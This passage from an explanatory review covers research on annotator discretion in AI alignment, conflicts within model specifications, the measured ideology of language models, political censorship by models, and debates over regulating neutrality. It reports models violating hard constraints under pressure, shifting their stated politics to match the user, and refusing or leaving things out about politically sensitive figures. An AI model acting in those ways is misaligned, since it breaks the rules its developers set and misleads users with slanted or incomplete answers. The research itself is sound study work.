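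Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. The table gives the main results as percentages, with discrepancy measured against the human annotators' general preferences.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
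| Mistral reward model | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3, before training | 66.1 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3, after training | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral, before training | 8.0 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral, after training | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |

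On HH, human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle was absolute. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" came near the bottom, as one would expect in a dataset about avoiding harm.

The fine-tuned reward models ranked the principles much as the humans did. PKU's annotators also judged helpfulness and safety separately, and the rankings from those judgements differed from the general human ranking by 25.6% and 32.1%. The reward models' rankings were closer to the general human ranking than the ranking from the annotators' safety judgements was.

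The language models did worse. According to the paper's text, Llama-3 and Mistral went against the consensus more than half the time, but the paper's table shows only 8 to 9% for Mistral on HH. Buyl and colleagues conclude that training with a reward model may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Tossing a coin would give an arbitrariness of 50% and, on average, a discrepancy of 50%. Both small models came fairly close to that on PKU, so they may simply have been bad at the task. The trained Llama-3's arbitrariness on HH has a margin of error of 6.3 points, which implies that the model expressed a preference in only about 55 consensus pairs, compared with roughly 1,200 for the humans. Training changed the scores little.

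The experiment also tested how the language model chose between two existing responses, whereas training with a reward model teaches it to write better ones. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) makes a related objection to evaluations that use fixed responses. A deployed model might answer an unclear request with a question or a refusal, but a fixed pair may include neither. Measuring how often a model does either requires looking at the responses it writes itself.

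### When is a choice arbitrary?

GPT-4o's own arbitrariness of less than 1% is weak evidence about its judgement, because GPT-4o also decided what the consensus was, a bias Buyl and colleagues point out. They also acknowledge that using GPT-4o this way may favour its perspective over human values, and that applying even a single principle such as "reject cruelty" takes discretion.

So a human who disagrees with the consensus may be right. If GPT-4o's consensus favors the worse response in 10% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the humans', then the humans' 28.9% disagreement rate on HH means they chose the worse response about 24% of the time. If the consensus is wrong in 20% of pairs, that figure falls to about 15%.

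The annotators also never agreed to follow these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A consensus can rest on one principle while the other 20 favor neither response, and an annotator may disagree for a good reason that isn't on the list, such as privacy. The experiment measured disagreement with GPT-4o's reading of a list the annotators hadn't seen, so "arbitrariness" is a loaded name for the result.

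Some of the disagreement is probably human error, though. On HH, the reward models trained on the human choices went against the consensus about 22% of the time, less often than the humans did, perhaps because training smoothed out some of the annotators' mistakes.

The priorities also depend on which principles are listed. In an experiment described in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), two language models proposed principles to explain the same set of human choices. One model's principles emphasised understanding the user's concerns and portraying characters well, while the other's emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The two sets predicted unseen choices almost equally well (65.7% and 66.0% accuracy), so a ranking can fit annotators' choices without describing their reasons.

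### Annotators as judges

Buyl and colleagues compare annotators with judges, who also have to apply general principles to cases that nobody foresaw. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that principles have weight and must be balanced against each other, whereas a rule either applies or doesn't. They take from H. L. A. Hart the demand that similar cases be treated similarly, and from Joseph Raz the idea that the rule of law requires power to be predictable and fair. These ideas still leave room for discretion, and Aharon Barak, another of their legal sources, argues that the rule of law is impossible without some of it.

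Courts control discretion in ways that alignment lacks. Precedents develop case by case, which leaves time for review and correction. Annotators' choices don't get this scrutiny, and those choices can affect millions of conversations once a developer deploys the model. Buyl and colleagues liken the current process to a "kangaroo court" and warn of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles creates a false impression of ethical compliance. They want datasets to include the reasons for difficult choices, and they want developers to publish measures of discretion with their models.

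This part of the comparison is convincing whatever the true rate of arbitrariness, because it concerns missing records and review. Their argument about fundamental rights is weaker. They call it a flagrant problem that freedom of expression ranked below "be helpful". But the low ranking is unsurprising, because the principle they tested tells the AI to avoid censorship even of "potentially harmful or offensive content", and the HH annotators were working on a dataset about avoiding harm. The paper also notes that freedom of expression can conflict with public safety.

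The legal comparison also suggests practical remedies. Buyl and colleagues build on Nicholas Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which circulated from 2024. Caputo argues that vague principles need a body of human decisions on varied cases to illustrate them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a computational version of the rules courts use to interpret statutes. It notes that the public proposals in Collective Constitutional AI included both accepting all races, religions and sexual orientations and banning the training of AI with "the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

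### How developers now rank their principles

Anthropic's early published account of its constitution, which Buyl and colleagues quote, said that the model used one principle at a time during training. This left open which principle should take priority in a conflict. OpenAI's current Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, is more explicit. It has five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline), and higher-level rules override lower-level ones.

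This ranking settles conflicts between levels but not within them. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec, including 190 at the root level and 108 at the guideline level. They used a language model to look for rules at the same level that no response could satisfy together, and confirmed five of the 13 candidates it found.

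In one of these conflicts, a user asks for explanatory comments on some code and wants only code in return. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another is that code should run. If the original code contains a syntax error, the model has to break one of these rules. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began internal discussions. Five conflicts among 405 rules may matter more than the number suggests, because the method can miss some and a single conflict can affect many conversations.

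Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts in models' behaviour by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request to include a "guaranteed" 50% saving in a presentation to a company's board. The responses of twelve models from four developers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Because the requests were designed to expose conflicts, this figure can't be compared with the 15 to 20% in the discretion paper.

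Three models then judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five OpenAI models failed on 5.1% of the requests where their responses differed most, compared with 1.1% of requests chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the Model Spec. Using three judges avoids the discretion paper's reliance on GPT-4o alone, but the judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, often because the Model Spec, though detailed, left them room to interpret its rules differently.

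*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) takes a more mathematical approach by treating each principle as a voter. Researchers can then use voting theory to study how training should combine the principles' votes, instead of leaving this to each annotator.

Models also have to follow a clear ranking in practice. Both the Model Spec and Anthropic's current constitution contain hard constraints, which are meant to be absolute as defined above. *BMMS* (2026) tested whether models follow them under pressure. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of the Model Spec's hard constraints, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, violated 31.7%. Two Claude models violated fewer of the same rules (22.0% and 23.2%), although Anthropic had no part in writing them.

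## What did he and his colleagues find about the politics of language models?

For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and ten colleagues studied the values of 19 models without asking the models about values. They had the models describe 3,991 well-known people, then measured how favourable the descriptions were. They treat each model's pattern of favourable and unfavourable judgements as that model's ideological stance.

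### From a description to a score

Earlier studies mostly gave models political questionnaires. But a model's answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options, and people rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) raises a similar objection, although Rozado had used such tests himself.

Buyl and colleagues wanted to find out how Claude, Anthropic's model, portrays the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, so they typed only "Tell me about Edward Snowden". Claude summarised his career, his 2013 leaks about US surveillance and their aftermath, and noted that some people consider him a hero and others a traitor. In a new conversation, the researchers presented the same text to Claude as something "someone wrote" and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. Claude had to pick one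 of five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive", and picked "neutral". In pilot tests, models refused much less often when they had to judge a stranger's text in a new conversation.

The researchers convert the five answers to scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so Snowden gets 0.5 from Claude in English. GPT-4 had also used each person's English Wikipedia summary to tag the causes they support or oppose, with 61 possible tags adapted from a scheme for analysing party manifestos. Snowden's tags include human rights, democracy, criticism of the United States and a positive attitude to Russia, and his 0.5 counts towards Claude's average for each. The Russia tag may reflect his asylum and citizenship there more than his opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that the tagging contains errors.

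The names came from Pantheon, a database of historical figures. Everyone on the list was born after 1850, was alive in 1920 or later, and has a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Politicians and activists qualified more easily than others, but the list also includes people such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku. Each model answered only in the UN languages it supports, which gave 77 combinations of model and language. The researchers collected 307,307 pairs of answers and kept 257,417 after removing refusals, descriptions that didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary and other unusable answers.

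Scores were higher overall in Arabic and Chinese than in the other languages, and it is not known whether "very positive" means the same in each, so the comparisons between languages and regions are relative. Suppose human rights advocates average 0.70 in both English and Chinese, while the average over all tags is 0.65 in English and 0.75 in Chinese. English would then count as relatively favourable to human rights advocates and Chinese as relatively unfavourable. Most descriptions were positive in every language, so a "less favourable" result rarely means that a model described someone negatively.

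### Differences by language, region and company

The researchers summarised the results by finding the direction along which the 77 sets of averages differed most. This direction, which they describe as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounts for 54.7% of the variance. The next most important direction, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order, accounts for 11.3%. These percentages don't measure how large the differences are. De Bie told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter at the scale on which people will use these models.

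The table shows which causes each group favoured. It compares languages with each other, Gemini and Grok with other American models in English, and Qwen and Wenxiaoyan with other Chinese models in Chinese.

| Language or model | Relatively favourable to people associated with |
| --- | --- |
| Arabic | Free markets, protectionism, technology and infrastructure |
| Chinese | China, supply-side economics |
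| English, French and Spanish | Human rights, equality, minority groups, the environment, the EU |
| Russian | Russia and the USSR, nationalisation, criticism of the West |
| Gemini (Google) | Inclusion, equity, sustainability |
| Grok (xAI) | National sovereignty, central authority, economic self-reliance |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Sustainability, disadvantaged groups, the US and Europe |
| Wenxiaoyan (Baidu) | Economic strategy, central planning, China and Russia |

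Differences between models from different regions mostly resembled the differences between prompting in those regions' main languages, and the two effects added up. American models prompted in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

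Models from the same country also differed. Meta's resembled Google's, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's were closer to xAI's, which is surprising given the companies' reputations. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the Chinese models Wenxiaoyan and Qwen differed because Baidu built Wenxiaoyan for the domestic market, whereas Alibaba wanted Qwen to do well on international leaderboards. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of either company's motives.

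### What changed between the versions

The first version of *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, from October 2024, covered 17 models and 4,339 people, in English and Chinese only. It included neither Grok nor any Russian models, so the contrast between Gemini and Grok dates from the January 2025 revision. The revision also softened the abstract, changing the claim that a model's stance "often reflects" its creators' worldview to "appears to reflect" it. According to Dolan, the version in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, which *Prompt Governance?* (2026) dates to January 2026, has the same numbers of models and people as the revision. The researchers had collected the answers in November and December 2024, so the comparisons between companies may no longer hold for their current models.

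The revision covers more of the world, but the October version separates the effects of language and region more clearly. It found that even when all models were prompted in English, Western ones were more favourable to supporters of human rights and multiculturalism than non-Western ones. Of the 15 models it tested in both English and Chinese, 14 shifted in the same direction when prompted in Chinese.

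In the revision, each region's average combines all the languages its models support. The three Russian models answered only in English and Russian, while GPT-4o and Claude answered in all six languages, so part of the apparent difference between Russian and Western models may be due to language. The result for Arabic countries, the most distinctive, is based on two fairly small models, Jais and Silma.

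Another problem with both versions is that each model rated its own descriptions. Two models could write the same text about Snowden and get different scores because one rated it as more flattering. Having a single panel of judges rate all the descriptions would separate what a model writes from how it rates text.

### Do models take after their creators?

The study's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and his colleagues measured the ideology of the models but inferred the creators' ideology from each company's location and reputation. They also say they didn't try to identify causes, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models. A developer might choose training texts that suit its views, or reward certain answers during fine-tuning. It might also do neither, and just have more text in its home language.

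Some results don't fit the paper's title well. In the October version, the French company Mistral's models rated supporters of the EU less favourably than other Western models did. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, seems to fit the title better. In French and Spanish, it was at the progressive end of the main axis. But it answered "very negative" unusually often, so its position may partly reflect how it uses the rating scale.

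Later research has tested one possible cause directly. In *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments already influence models through the media they control. They found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. The share was as high as 24% among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions.

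They then trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, further on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Consistent with this, when human raters blindly compared commercial models' answers, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one in 75.3% of cases. The experiment shows that state media can cause such a shift, but not how much of the shift in any commercial model it explains.

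This supports Buyl's finding about language but complicates the claim in his title. Meta created Llama, but the Chinese government could still influence it by filling the Chinese-language web with its own text. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) also found a language effect, using a different method. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, they asked eight models about the leaders of 197 countries, using 39 questions from opinion surveys, and found the models more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin than in English.

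State media can also reach users without being in the training data, because many AI systems now search the web before answering. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found no overall preference for state-controlled media in AI citations. But when researchers asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations went to state-controlled outlets, compared with 6.0% in English. State media may have more influence in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), they make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

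A study from Brazil raises the question of whether models have a stable stance. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models how far they agreed with 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. When given no information about the user, 20 leaned left and only a version of Grok leaned right, although the researchers caution that their left-wing and right-wing statements may not be perfectly balanced. When told that the user was right-wing, all 21 moved right, and most ended up on the right side of the scale. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models.

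So a model's default stance may matter less once it has information about the user. This doesn't contradict the Ghent study, in which the models had no such information, as when someone looks up a name in a new conversation. Soares and colleagues also used rating scales and stated the user's politics outright, which may produce larger shifts than the hints in an ordinary conversation. Even so, their results make it risky to treat a model's average score as the fixed property that the word "ideology" suggests.

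### What models leave out

The ideology study discarded refusals, some of which were politically interesting. For example, when asked in Russian to rate its description of Alexei Navalny, the Russian model GigaChat replied with a request to change the subject. The censorship study led by Noels examines such cases, using mostly the same answers.

Noels and colleagues selected 14 models and 2,371 people with a direct role in politics. They call it hard censorship when a model refuses to answer, and soft censorship when it answers but leaves out something important. They use the word "censorship" without assuming that anyone intended it, since a model may also refuse because it doesn't know the person.

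Refusals made up only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers, but some models refused far more often than others. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese people than about others. With its default safety filters, Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues conclude that developers mainly tailor censorship to their domestic audiences, though many models did not show this pattern.

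Some refusals were error messages or identical prewritten texts, which suggests that a separate filter blocked the answer. Others varied in wording and probably came from the model itself. Gemini's high refusal rate seems to be due to its filters, because it refused less often when the researchers tested it with most of them switched off. However, the two tests used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

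Soft censorship is harder to measure because it requires a standard for what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues based that standard on the models' own answers. If answers from at least 80% of the models accuse a politician of a particular crime, for instance, an answer that omits the accusation counts as soft censorship. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but by this measure it often left things out.

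That result is fragile. On crimes, the models reached the 80% threshold for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models are Western, so a Western view of what matters is more likely to count as the consensus. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most models, and shorter answers leave out more regardless of any political slant.

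The evidence on refusals is stronger. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models 145 political questions and found that Chinese models refused substantially more often than others. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so technical differences can't fully explain it. The gap between Chinese and other models was also larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts, so a model's origin seems to affect refusals more than the prompt's language does. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove that regulation is the cause.

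### Persuasion and trust

A slanted description matters more if it changes what readers believe. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Rogiers, Noels, Buyl and De Bie, reviews experiments in politics, marketing, public health and charitable giving, and concludes that in some of them models persuaded people at least as well as humans did. How persuasive a message is depends partly on how it is personalised and whether it is labelled as AI-generated. Most of this research tests messages designed to persuade, so it doesn't show how much a reader's opinion of Snowden would change after asking a model about him once.

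Models also increasingly read each other's output. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), Buyl and colleagues compared how much models said they trusted another model with how they behaved, such as how easily the other model persuaded them. The two measures were barely correlated or even negatively correlated. This supports the approach of the ideology study, which inferred a model's attitudes from its responses to an ordinary task instead of asking for its opinions.

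### Should the law require neutrality?

Buyl and colleagues draw on the philosophers Michel Foucault, Antonio Gramsci and Chantal Mouffe to argue that what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology, so they don't want readers to conclude that models are "biased" and need correcting. A description of Snowden has to cover both the surveillance he exposed and the charges against him, and people with different politics will disagree about how much space each should get. A law that demands neutrality therefore lets whoever enforces it decide what is neutral, which invites political abuse.

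Buyl and his colleagues recommend that regulators require transparency about the design choices that affect a model's stance, and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Mouffe holds that democracy needs open competition between opposing views, which would make the variety they found among models healthy.

De Bie takes the argument further in *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?* (De Bie, 2026). He compares control of AI models with the English licensing order of 1643, which required approval for every book before printing and which John Milton attacked in *Areopagitica*. He would give developers as much freedom as existing law allows and break up monopolies, much as democracies have done with the media. He told Dolan that the aim might be a "freedom of AI" modelled on the freedom of the press. The study that Buyl co-wrote doesn't make this comparison. Discover Magazine drew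 a different lesson from the study's first version in *AI systems reflect the ideology of their creators say scientists*, concluding that clear regulation of language models is crucial.

De Bie also says that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, shared the study with the caption "Imagine an all-powerful woke AI". De Bie takes this to mean that Musk considers Grok the most neutral model, which others would dispute. The anecdote illustrates disagreement about which model is neutral, but that disagreement alone doesn't prove that neutrality is meaningless.

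Supporters of neutrality rules can also avoid defining a political midpoint by requiring a model to treat similar requests alike. For example, it would have to write equally good speeches for and against a tax cut, and give left-wing and right-wing users the same facts. The Brazilian study measured a failure of this kind without first deciding which position was neutral. According to Soares and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed their own tests for political bias and even-handedness. Such tests can't determine what a description of Snowden should emphasise, and a consistently partisan model could pass some of them, but they would detect some of the worst cases.

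The press comparison is also less one-sided than De Bie suggests. Britain, for example, protects the freedom of its newspapers but requires broadcasters to be impartial. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* found that in countries with more press freedom, public service broadcasters have a larger share of news traffic and state-controlled media have a smaller one. This is only a correlation, but public obligations and a free press can coexist.

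Current rules differ widely in how strict they are. China requires generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values". In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on including these requirements in contracts. Developers can still offer other models to the public, though the requirements of such a large customer may influence those as well.

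The order comes close to Buyl's position in one respect, because it allows vendors to disclose ideological judgements through documents such as test results or their instructions to the model. But it also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogma" that models shouldn't favour. A government with different politics would have chosen another example, which is the danger Buyl and his colleagues describe.

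De Bie mainly criticizes the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". He fears that this vague term will let the European Commission steer what people read. The comparison with the licensing order is exaggerated, because the Act doesn't require official approval of each model before release. The accompanying code of practice also concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, although it includes harmful manipulation.

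Competition may not solve the problem either. The shift towards the Chinese government's view appears in models from several rival companies, probably because they all train on the same Chinese-language web. Breaking up a monopoly would not change that text, so users who switched models would still meet much of the same slant. Transparency is the more useful part of Buyl's proposal for this kind of influence, provided it covers the training data as well as the developer's own rules.
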